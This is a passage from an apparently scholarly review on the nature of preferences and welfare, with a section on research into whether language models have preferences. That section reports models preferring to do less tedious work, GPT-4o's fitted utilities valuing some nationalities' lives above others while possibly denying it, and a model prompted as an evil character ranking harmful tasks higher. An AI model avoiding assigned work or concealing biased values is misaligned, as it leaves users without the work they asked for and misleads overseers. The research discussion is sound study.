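In 1996 Plott, who had earlier tried to explain away preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. On his account, people answer impulsively at first in an unfamiliar situation, then learn to choose what they prefer through incentives, repetition and feedback. If he is right, people who answer each question only once in an experiment would be choosing before they had finished learning.

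Some evidence supports this. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) varied the incentives and how participants gave their answers, and placed participants in markets. Collins and James (2015) report that these changes made reversals less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went equally often in both directions, as they would if people were making random slips. Collins and James themselves attribute reversals to the way people have to respond, combined with randomness in their choices.

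But people in a market also see what others bid, so their prices may converge because they copy one another. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having 53 students bid against each other, in groups of six to eight, for payments to hear the unpleasant sound. Some groups first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. For the longest sound, the average bids were 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group became more alike, but the gap between the 10-cent and $1 groups did not narrow. It should have narrowed if the students were discovering prices they already had in mind. Cox and Grether's bidders also adjusted their bids towards the market price, so self-discovery may not fully explain their improvement.

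Stability over time is further evidence that people already have preferences. In 2017 the psychologist Renato Frey and colleagues reported that people's descriptions of how much risk they take were fairly stable over six months, much more so than their choices in gambling tasks. This suggests that people have lasting attitudes to risk, although a single set of gambles may measure them badly. Stable answers to only one kind of question are limited evidence, because people whose preferences depend on context, or who remember their earlier answers, would give them too.

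### What the accounts of preference predict

If a preference is only a pattern in choices, it is hard to say what the student in the transcript prefers. He chooses the safe bet over the long shot but sets a higher selling price on the long shot, and setting a price is also a choice between a bet and a sum of money. A behaviourist could follow Thoma's rule that an option's description should include whatever affects the choice, and treat "the long shot when selling" and "the long shot when comparing" as different options. The student is then consistent, but his choices between bets no longer help to predict his prices. Anchored prices are easier for a behaviourist to accept. If someone's prices form a consistent pattern after the first one, on this view she has a preference from then on, and there is no further question about whether it is genuine.

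A disposition can exist before anyone triggers it. The student could have been disposed all along to choose the safe bet but ask a higher price for the long shot, so context-dependent preferences are not a problem for Guala or Schwitzgebel. Anchoring is more of a problem, because a business student may be disposed to offer $56 for a keyboard after thinking of a high number and $16 after thinking of a low one. She has both dispositions beforehand, but neither offer seems to be what she thinks the keyboard is worth. Someone who identifies preferences with dispositions therefore has to say which circumstances reveal a preference and which distort it.

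The simplest neural theory, on which the brain stores one value for each bet and uses it for every purpose, predicts that people will choose the bet they price higher, apart from random errors. Reversals count heavily against this theory. A theory on which the brain calculates values when it needs them can explain them better. Researchers who tracked eye movements found that people looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when bidding, so the same brain might calculate a different value for each task. The values would still be real quantities in the brain, but they would not exist until the person was asked to choose or bid.

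The view that a preference is a judgement fits the anchoring experiments well. On Moran's account, someone asked what she wants often answers by making up her mind, and she may then keep to her answer, as Ariely and colleagues suppose. Choice blindness is harder for this view to explain. A participant who sincerely praises the woman he did not choose seems to have reversed his judgement of who is more attractive within moments. Perhaps he has changed his mind without noticing, or perhaps he is inventing a reason and has made no new judgement. Asking him to choose again, without swapping the photographs, would help to show which.

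Interpretivists can accept all of this without deciding where the preferences are stored. The best interpretation of the student may include two preferences, and the best interpretation of Anna may include a range of prices.

### Subtracting the mistakes

Many economists who accept these findings still want to know what people really prefer. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what someone would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it tacitly models a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that interferes with what the agent wants.

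Suppose Anna takes cake when the canteen puts cake at the front of the counter and fruit when it puts fruit there. An economist who wants to purify her preferences will say that at least one of these choices was a mistake, because the position of the food should not matter. But Anna may have reasoned correctly both times and felt more like eating whatever was in front of her, since correct reasoning doesn't require her appetite to stay the same. To say that she really prefers cake or fruit, the economist has to assume she has a preference that doesn't depend on the display, which is the point in dispute.

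In reply, Hausman questioned three of their criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Some purification is certainly harmless, because we can say that Tony, Guala's misinformed diner, would rather have gone to Vesuvio without imagining a second agent inside him.

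Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a more general defence. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so an economist can ask what Anna's preferences would be if they were coherent without supposing that some part of her already reasons perfectly.

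This answers the charge about the inner agent, but there is usually more than one way to make someone's attitudes coherent. The student with the two bets could lower his price for the long shot or start choosing it. Sometimes evidence favors one correction. Another student in the same experiment admitted that he had looked at the prize when pricing a long shot and had forgotten that the odds were 29 to 7 against him, so it makes sense to correct his price. We have no such evidence about someone who has considered both answers carefully and stands by them.

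There is even less to recover when preferences are vague. If Anna thinks any price from £4 to £9 would be fair for the tea, coherence may require her to settle on one, but it doesn't determine which. An economist who reported £6 as her true price would be making that decision for her.

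## Whether language models that choose coherently have preferences

Companies build language models such as ChatGPT by training a neural network to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then training it further to answer as a helpful assistant. These models can choose between options despite having no human brain or upbringing, so philosophers have begun to use them to test accounts of preference. Researchers can also ask a model each question in a new conversation, so it can't remember its earlier answers and keep to them, as people in pricing experiments can.

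### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

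They then assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, around an average μ and with a variance σ². On this assumption, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.5 and a kayak 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The averages differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found the averages and variances that best fitted each model's choices, and checked them against comparisons they had left out.

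The fit improved with model size. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. The utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked outright.

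Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The shortage of cycles is weak evidence for this. A program that always picks the description with more letters never produces a cycle, and letter count is a perfect utility function for it, but it ranks pieces of text rather than states of the world. The gambles are better evidence, since counting letters would not make a program sensitive to probabilities. A more direct test is to ask about the same outcomes in a different way.

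### Changing the question

Several studies from 2025 suggest that the preferences a model appears to have depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues found that the method of elicitation strongly affected how consistent a model's values seemed. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and found that the two often diverged. For example, a model might first say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decide what to do when it controls the trolley. A difference between the two answers need not be incoherent, because the detailed case can contain something that the general question left out.

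*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives a clearer case of incoherence. Its tests of six models rejected the hypothesis that a model's numerical answers to different kinds of question all reflect a single utility, measured in dollars. Changing the kind of question sometimes reversed which of two offers ranked higher, much as people may choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

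Other results point to more stability. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine models generate preferences about flights, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model influenced the results more than the wording did. But the models were standing in for survey respondents, so this is weak evidence about any preferences of their own. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that a model's ordering of options stays relatively stable while the intensity of its preferences does not, and that the instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent. If that holds generally, rewording a question should change numerical answers and close decisions but not clear rankings. People with a vague range of acceptable prices behave similarly.

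### Choices with consequences

Early studies, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, relied heavily on survey-style questions, whose answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues instead made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, a model could convert either 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius in some trials, and write either 20 or 40 crossword clues in others. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks requiring the same amount of output, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Developers are unlikely to have trained models to show this pattern, since their customers want models that will do tedious work.

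In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had the models choose which of two questions to answer. Some were "leisure" questions, composed to call for the kind of writing the models had produced when they could write about anything they liked. Nearly every model chose these more often than any category of real questions from the website Quora. The models therefore seem to show the same preference in free writing and in forced choice. But they also favoured well-written questions, and a language model wrote the leisure questions while members of the public wrote the Quora ones, so better prose may explain part of the result.

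Six of the 20 models also strongly favoured whichever question was in a particular position. This position bias produces cycles but isn't a preference about the questions themselves. When Wang and colleagues excluded these models, more capable models still tended to have fewer cycles, though the trend was somewhat weaker. In a third experiment, on tasks from real occupations, no clear trend remained after they excluded the models with strong position biases.

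Having to do the task gives a language model a stake in its choice only if the work matters to it. Students who bet real money already want money, but nobody has independent evidence that 20 more conversions are a burden to a language model. Wang and colleagues don't need such evidence, because by "preference" they mean a disposition to choose.

Preferences normally affect more than choices. A person who cares about a charity may write a better essay if winning a prize would fund it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven models. The utilities they fitted by Mazeika and colleagues' method predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome,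 which the model ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. They picked the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

The models could do better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. They also responded to the sponsor, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. A defender of the utilities could reply that most of the low-ranked outcomes still saved lives, so a conscientious writer would do her best for them too. But she should then also write better for a preferred outcome than for none, and the models did not.

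### Looking inside the network

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched for an internal state that explains a model's choices. They fitted utilities to the choices that two models, Gemma and Qwen, made among thousands of tasks. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the network's internal activity as it processes the task's description. On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

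Such a probe might only be detecting a task's topic, so Gilg and colleagues also altered the activity. They strengthened the pattern the probe had found while Gemma read one task and weakened it while Gemma read the other. This made Gemma choose the first task about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when they did the opposite. The evidence resembles that from electrical stimulation of monkeys' brains, but the researchers had much finer control. However, the same method did not work on Qwen, and other patterns in the network also track the utilities. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions for an internal state to count as a belief, including that it guides output and occurs across different domains. The pattern in Gemma guides choices between tasks, but if preferences must meet similar conditions, it would also have to guide other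 kinds of decision.

### What philosophers have concluded

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) treat internal representation and action as separate questions. They describe a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein argue from such findings that language models represent the world. They think it is still open whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Both questions matter because the Othello network can represent the board and produce legal moves without preferring to win. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives a reason to doubt that language models have such stable dispositions.

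Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it is based on. But models also invent names for new things, and such a name cannot inherit its reference from earlier text, because nobody had used it for that thing. An intention to name the thing would explain this easily, so interpretivists can attribute that intention to the model even if it is not conscious and nobody can find the intention in the network. The argument supports attributing only simple attitudes to models, because a model could intend to name something without ranking 500 states of the world.

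Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) gives interpretivists a way to choose between rival theories of a system's beliefs and desires. Berger and Dung (2026) report in *Mask or Mind?* that, on this view, the best theory is the one that best combines accuracy, precision and tractability. "It wants to produce whatever text its training made likely" might never be wrong, but nobody could use it to predict what ChatGPT will do next. "It wants to be helpful" is much easier to use, although it would not predict an aversion to tedious work. By the same test, fitted utilities are worth adding if they help predict behaviour other than the forced choices. They help predict a model's answers to open-ended questions, but not how well it will write.

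Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA imitated a therapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, yet she asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded, but Mallory thinks they were imagining that the program was talking to them. People can learn facts from make-believe, as when someone finds Crotone on a map by thinking of Italy as a boot. In the same way, pretending that a chatbot has preferences could help people predict what it will do.

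Mallory's view applies only to the words of the chatbots of the time. If the answer "A" is literally meaningless, it cannot report a preference, which is a problem for any study that relies on asking models what they prefer. It is less of a problem for studies in which a model chooses a task and does it. Mallory also allows that a network may contain real representations even if its output is meaningless, so the pattern in Gemma could be such a representation.

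### Whose preferences they would be

When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe's estimates changed. It had rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, and now it rated the harmful ones higher. Either the model's preferences had changed or the new preferences belonged to the character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss several things to which a language model's mental states might belong:

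- The network itself. It does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that, according to Goldstein and Lederman, no single set of beliefs and desires predicts it adequately.
- The hardware. One conversation may pass through computers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.
- The network as it runs in a single conversation. Chalmers prefers a version on which the same individual continues even if the company switches to another network halfway through.
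- The character, either within one conversation or wherever the network plays it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doesn't count a conversation as a single agent because he thinks too little besides the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network stores the results of its earlier processing and uses them for each new word. In one fairly small model, a prediction that follows 100 earlier words or parts of words draws on 64,000 connections to these stored results.

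If preferences belong to single conversations, the utility studies become harder to interpret. A cycle takes three choices, but researchers who ask each question in a new conversation get only one choice from each. They are then pooling the answers of many short-lived agents, and a shortage of cycles shows that these agents are alike. The results may still show what each agent *would* have chosen, since all the agents start from the same network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory of revealed preference assumes a single agent, and advises treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system and not as evidence of a stable utility function.

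The evil character's ranking of tasks had a slight negative correlation with the default assistant's (−0.15), yet a probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil character's ranking to some extent (0.24). The two characters seem to share some of the machinery for ranking tasks while ranking them differently. That favours assigning the preferences to characters, but Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on Qwen's default assistant predicted almost nothing about a version of Qwen retrained as a sadist.

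Some researchers say that a model only plays characters, as an actor plays Hamlet without wanting revenge. We can distinguish the actor's preferences from Hamlet's because the actor also makes choices offstage. Berger and Dung argue that if a model behaves like the assistant character in almost every situation, those who call this role play have to explain how it differs from having the assistant's desires.

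### Which accounts ask for more than coherence

According to revealed preference theory, any system that chooses coherently has preferences. This implies that even the letter-counting program prefers longer descriptions, which the theory's defenders can accept if they use "preference" only as a technical term. For those who treat preferences as a modelling device, a language model has preferences if a utility function predicts its choices well.

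Guala's dispositional account also requires choices to respond to the drawbacks of each option and to the agent's beliefs. The experiment with short and long tasks comes close to testing this, so a model might have a real preference about tedious work without having one about American and Japanese lives. Interpretivists have to make sense of everything a system does, including the essays that got no better when a preferred outcome was at stake. Functionalists can say the pattern in Gemma plays part of the role of a preference, since it changes with the situation and controls choices, but they would also expect a preference to affect effort. These experiments don't test for pleasure or disappointment, which someone might also require for a preference.

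On the view that a preference is a commitment, GPT-4o's denial that it values some nationalities above others could matter more than the exchange rate implied by its choices, provided it treated those choices as mistakes. An experimenter could show a model its inconsistent answers and see whether it corrected them, as some of the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments did. But if the model started its next conversation with no memory of the correction, any commitment it had made might last only as long as the first conversation.

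## Whether satisfying a preference matters on each account

If a language model usually picks the shorter of two dull tasks, its developer could always give it the shorter one. This may or may not be good for the model, and a similar question arises for people. Anna might be better off if she gets what she prefers, or her preference might give someone else a reason to help her get it. Accounts of what preferences are differ in how well they can explain why preferences would matter in either of these ways.

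### Getting what one prefers and being better off

Philosophers use "welfare" to mean what is good for a person herself. According to preference-satisfaction theories, she is better off to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Rival theories hold that welfare consists in mental states such as pleasure, or in goods such as health and friendship, whatever she thinks of them. Satisfying a preference need not produce a feeling of satisfaction. If Anna prefers that an old friend recover from an illness, the recovery satisfies her preference even if she never hears of it.

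The simplest version of the theory counts every preference a person actually has. This is hard to accept because preferences can rest on mistakes. Tony, for example, preferred going to Bella Napoli because he wrongly thought Vesuvio was closed.

People also prefer things for reasons unconnected with their own good. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who acts from sympathy feels better when the other person does, while someone who acts from commitment does what she thinks right even though she expects to be worse off. In Sen's example, a boy lets his friend choose between a large apple and a small one, and the friend takes the large one. The boy complains, but when asked, he says he would have taken the small apple, which is the one he got. Sen points out that the boy would have no complaint if he would have taken it from sympathy. His anger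 suggests that he would have taken it from commitment, in which case his choice would not have shown which apple was better for him.

Preferences in Hausman's sense include commitments, so a theory of welfare that uses such preferences has to exclude some of them. This is difficult if a preference is only a pattern in choices, since sympathy and commitment can lead someone to choose the same apple.

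### Informed preferences

Many defenders of the theory count only the preferences people would have under better conditions. Ideal versions count the preferences a person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, supposes that she would no longer want to read and learn if she already knew everything publicly available. The absence of that desire would not show whether reading is in her interest now. Informed versions require only accurate information about the options and reasonable consistency.

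Fumagalli defends informed versions against five objections, two of which resemble the complaints about preference purification. Like Beck, he replies that the theory sets conditions on preferences, not on how people form them. He adds that economists can often reconstruct such preferences from the consistent part of someone's choices, or report a range of prices when her answers vary. Experiments also show that people tend to revise intransitive choices once they notice them.

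The philosopher Richard Kraut raises the more basic objection that something is not good for a person simply because she wants it, however well informed she is. Fumagalli answers that a defender need not list everything that is good for people, and that many cases are not in dispute. He adds that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". But if we can identify those payoffs separately, this tendency shows only that informed preferences are a good guide to welfare, which Kraut could accept.

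Fumagalli also considers the complaint that defenders mean different things by "preference". He thinks they can use different conceptions for different models and policies. This works well enough when someone has the same preferences under each conception, which is not always the case.

### Preferences as evidence

Economists can use preferences to measure welfare without claiming that welfare consists in satisfying them. Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for people when people are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Anna's choice of lunch is good evidence of what will benefit her. Her choice between two pension funds she does not understand is much weaker evidence, and so is her vote, which she may cast for other people's sake.

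Sarch objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough (*Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, 2015). An indicator is hard to test without some independent idea of what it indicates. Fumagalli adds that the two conditions often fail, and that the evidential view then offers little guidance. Hausman accepts something close to this in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), arguing that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. Hersch also doubts the evidential view, but mentions a democratic reason for satisfying people's preferences that does not depend on their well-being (*Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, 2015).

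The evidential view assumes less about preferences than the theories it replaces. A summary of Anna's choices can be evidence of her welfare even if nothing in her corresponds to a ranking, provided her choices respond to what is good for her. Someone who thinks preferences are a modelling device can therefore accept the view, but will need another account of what makes Anna's life go well.

### A smoker who wants her cigarettes hidden

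Nina buys a packet of cigarettes every morning. Every evening she asks her flatmate Ben to hide what is left, and the next morning she asks for it back. Ben wants to give her what she prefers.

If preferences are patterns in choices, Nina's choices seem inconsistent until Ben describes the options in more detail. He can say that when she has a craving she prefers to smoke, and when she plans the next day she prefers to have no cigarettes within reach. He can then predict what she will do, but he still doesn't know whether to return the packet.

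Economists' models of addiction lead to different conclusions about whether Ben should give Nina the cigarettes. In the "rational addiction" model of Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, smokers take full account of future harm. If a cigarette gives Nina 10 units of pleasure now and does 9 units of harm later, smoking is worth it to her, and Ben should hand over the packet.

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi describe a rival model in *Is Addiction Rational?* (2001), in which smokers give extra weight to the present. Suppose the pleasure is only 6, and Nina halves the weight of anything that happens after today. In the morning she compares a pleasure of 6 with a harm of 4.5 and smokes. The evening before, both lie in the future, so she compares 3 with 4.5 and wants the packet hidden.

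Gruber and Köszegi found that smokers react to tax increases after legislators pass them but before they take effect. Both models predict this, and the researchers could not tell the models apart using consumption data. Yet the models imply different policies. On the first, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to others, while on the second it should also tax them for the harm smokers do to themselves. A tax worth 4.5 units would make up for the harm Nina ignores in the morning, and she would not smoke, since 6 − 4.5 − 4.5 is less than zero.

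Nina's request to Ben is evidence for the second model, because in the first model she has no reason to hide her cigarettes from herself. But even the second model does not determine whose preference should count. As Rasmusen (2012) explains, Gruber and Köszegi treat a smoker as a series of selves and choose to maximise the utility of the first self. Nothing in Nina's behaviour requires that choice, which favours the Nina who plans over the Nina who craves a cigarette.

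The dispositional account gives Ben more guidance. Suppose that when he refuses to return the packet, Nina is angry for ten minutes and grateful for the rest of the week. Most of her dispositions to feel, speak and plan fit a preference for quitting, and Schwitzgebel could say that she prefers, on the whole, to quit. But her disposition to smoke is just as real as her disposition to be grateful. Ben needs a reason to give the craving less weight, and its brevity is not enough, because a pleasure can be worth having even if the regret lasts longer.

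On an account that follows Frankfurt or Watson, Nina prefers not to smoke because she endorses her desire not to smoke or judges quitting worthwhile. This account gives Ben the clearest advice. It also explains why her preference should have some authority with him, since it is her own view of how to live. It may not explain why satisfying the preference would benefit her. If she wholeheartedly endorsed smoking, she would prefer to smoke on this account, but smoking might still be bad for her. Ben may also have a reason to hide the packet because he agreed to, whatever she prefers.

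### If the preference is only part of a model

The main objection to treating preferences as only a model is that it leaves Ben without a reason to act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that contradictory preferences can fit the same behaviour equally well. If no fact about Nina favours one attribution, Ben satisfies her preference by hiding the packet according to one model and by handing it over according to another. He could choose whichever model is easier to use, but his convenience can hardly determine what is good for Nina.

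In a passage that Hausman (2012) quotes, Gul and Pesendorfer count a policy as better for someone if and only if she would choose it. Economists may use "better" in this technical sense, but the definition does not by itself give a minister a reason to adopt the policy.

This objection shows that the modelling view has an unwelcome consequence, but it does not show that the view is false. There may be no fact about what Nina prefers, and her welfare may consist in something else, such as health or pleasure. The objection supports realism only for someone who is already confident that satisfying preferences matters in itself.

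### Respecting what people choose

In her defence of welfare economics, Thoma suggests that the field may not need a theory of what is good for people. By "welfare" she means whatever measure economists use to take account of a policy's effects on individuals. A government might defer to people's own views because it respects their autonomy, or because it should not take sides between different ideas of a good life. It could do this even if it thought some people were wrong about what is good for them.

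Respect for choice seems to fit the modelling view well, because a choice is a real event whatever preferences turn out to be. But people's choices conflict, and Thoma handles this by looking beyond them to people's desires for features of the options, such as how tasty, healthy or cheap a snack is. She bases welfare on these desires, which people combine into a preference only when they have to choose. On her view, economists should defer to that preference unless they have clear evidence of a mistake. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie because she does not know that it contains no meat.

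Thoma recommends that economists, once they have set such mistakes aside, use a test devised by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. On this test, one option is unambiguously better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If a cafeteria customer never takes liquorice, wherever it is displayed, any other snack on offer is better for her. If her choice between chocolate and bananas depends on the display, it is indeterminate which is better for her.

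Thoma thus relies on real desires instead of real preferences. These desires exist before the choice, and the choice can serve them well or badly. Anyone who regards desires as a modelling device too would face the original objection again.

Her proposal is also little help to Ben. Nina's choices about cigarettes vary with the time of day, so unless one of them is a clear mistake, there is no definite answer about which serves her better. Robert Sugden proposes that people are better off whenever they gain options without losing any. On that test, Ben makes Nina better off if he leaves the packet on the table, even though she has asked him not to.

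Thoma raises another worry about her own proposal. If economists should respect people's judgements about what to aim at, even when those judgements are wrong, it is not obvious why economists may correct people's judgements about how to achieve those aims.

### Agents with alien goals

Realists also need to explain why anyone should satisfy a preference. Even if a neuroscientist proved that Nina prefers to quit, that alone would not show that Ben should help her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this problem by asking what an altruist should do for agents whose goals are very unlike her own. He is mainly concerned with altruists who think there are no objective facts about what is good for anyone.

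Carlsmith argues that an altruist who gives people what she considers good for them will sometimes go against what they still want after careful reflection. He would rather someone raised the chance of a wonderful future for humanity by 5 per cent than sent him on a luxury cruise, even if he would never see that future. A benefactor who cared only about his welfare in the usual sense would buy him the cruise.

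If the altruist tries to satisfy all preferences impartially, she may have to serve some strange ones. Carlsmith imagines a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If there were enough of these machines in distant star systems, she could have to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives. She could also have to cause suffering in a desert if enough sadists wanted it, even though none of them would ever see it.

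He thinks it is less bad to accept the first horn and admit that altruists rely partly on their own idea of a good life. He would still do a lot to help others on their own terms. He would happily make some paperclips for a conscious machine that deeply hoped for them. He has much less sympathy for an unconscious factory that turns everything it has into paperclips, although both rank more paperclips above fewer.

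The comparison suggests that other people have reason to satisfy a ranking only when something else accompanies it, perhaps the capacity to feel. So a preference can be real and still not matter. But the modelling view also has trouble explaining why preferences matter. Carlsmith notes that if attributing preferences is just a compact way to predict behaviour, we may end up attributing them to thermostats and forest fires, and it becomes harder to believe that satisfying preferences matters for its own sake.

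### Interpreting people by what is good for them

Interpretivists could try to build a connection between preference and welfare into their account of interpretation. On Williams's theory, the correct interpretation of Nina makes her out to be as responsive to reasons as possible, and illness gives her a reason to stop smoking. An interpreter who assumes that people mostly want what is good for them will tend to conclude that she prefers to quit. This would help explain why satisfying people's preferences usually benefits them.

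But this explains people's preferences by what is good for them, so it would be circular to then explain what is good for them by their preferences. An interpreter who relied too heavily on the assumption that people prefer what is good for them would also never discover that someone prefers what is bad for her.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a milder assumption, that people make rational use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits save the effort of planning, so Nina's morning cigarette may be a poor guide to what she wants. Decisions she has thought about for longer, such as her request to Ben, should count for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may succeed where a preference for simple explanations fails. They recommend it partly because it treats people as rational while allowing for mistakes, so they do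 not present it as a neutral reading of behaviour.

### Rankings without reasons

More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues aim to show that preferences, which only rank options, are too "thin" to represent human values. Values such as health, beauty and helpfulness are thick concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. If Ben knows only that Nina ranks quitting above smoking, he cannot tell whether to buy her nicotine patches. They would suit her if she wants to quit because she is worried about her lungs, but not if she hates depending on nicotine.

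A utility function can include health and independence as separate features and add them up, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumes people can always weigh such values against each other. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then acts on a ranking that may be incomplete.

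They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and adds that current training methods treat preferences, and the values behind them, as uniform and unchanging.

The argument does not show that preferences are unreal, since a temperature is also a summary and is real. But if Nina's ranking comes from her concern for her health, Ben's reason to help her probably does too, and he learns from the ranking only which outcome that concern leads her to prefer.

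### Policies that change what people prefer

Preferences are even harder to use as a standard when a policy changes them. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues, in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* (2022), point out that campaigns against smoking succeeded partly because people's preferences changed, and study how climate policies might also change preferences. An economist evaluating such a policy has to decide whether to use people's preferences from before or after it.

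In *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), Beck, who had earlier defended preference purification, proposes a way to avoid this decision. One of his examples is Ljubljana's plan to ban cars from the city centre, which many residents opposed but most approved of once it was in place. Some may have learned that the shops would stay open. Others may favour whatever arrangement exists, in which case neither their earlier nor their later view is obviously the true one. Looking for the preference that best fits their other attitudes may not help, because living with the ban can change those attitudes too.

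Beck therefore treats a preference as a range. In an example he takes from Bernheim, Simon would sell his football tickets for €20 when thinking about his career and for €30 when thinking about the match. He would ask €100 if he wrongly believed the tickets were for seats. Beck discards the €100 price because it rests on a mistake, and concludes that the tickets are worth between €20 and €30 to Simon. Buying them for him at €10 would clearly benefit him.

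Sometimes the range is too wide to be useful. Suppose an energy-saving appliance is equally likely to save its owner €1,500 or lose her €1,000. If she counts losses double, it is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2,000 = −€250 to her. If a law made such appliances standard, she might come to count gains and losses equally, and it would be worth €250. Her preferences then cannot show whether the law is good for her. In such cases Beck adopts the evidential view, so that economists can use other evidence about welfare to choose a value within the range. They should not choose a value outside the range, because a policy that people would not choose under any suitable conditions would be illegitimate.

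Beck acknowledges that this is a reframing, since the same behaviour could equally show several precise preferences that depend on context. He chooses ranges because they are more useful for evaluating policies. On this point he treats preferences much as a modeller would. This does not undermine his account of welfare, because on the evidential view welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences.

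The limits are also less secure than they look. A government could widen the range by campaigning to make its policy popular, and unless the campaign misled people, Beck's rule would give no reason to ignore its effects. Other evidence about welfare may shift in the same way. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions can shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives, so reports of happiness may change even when those lives have not improved.
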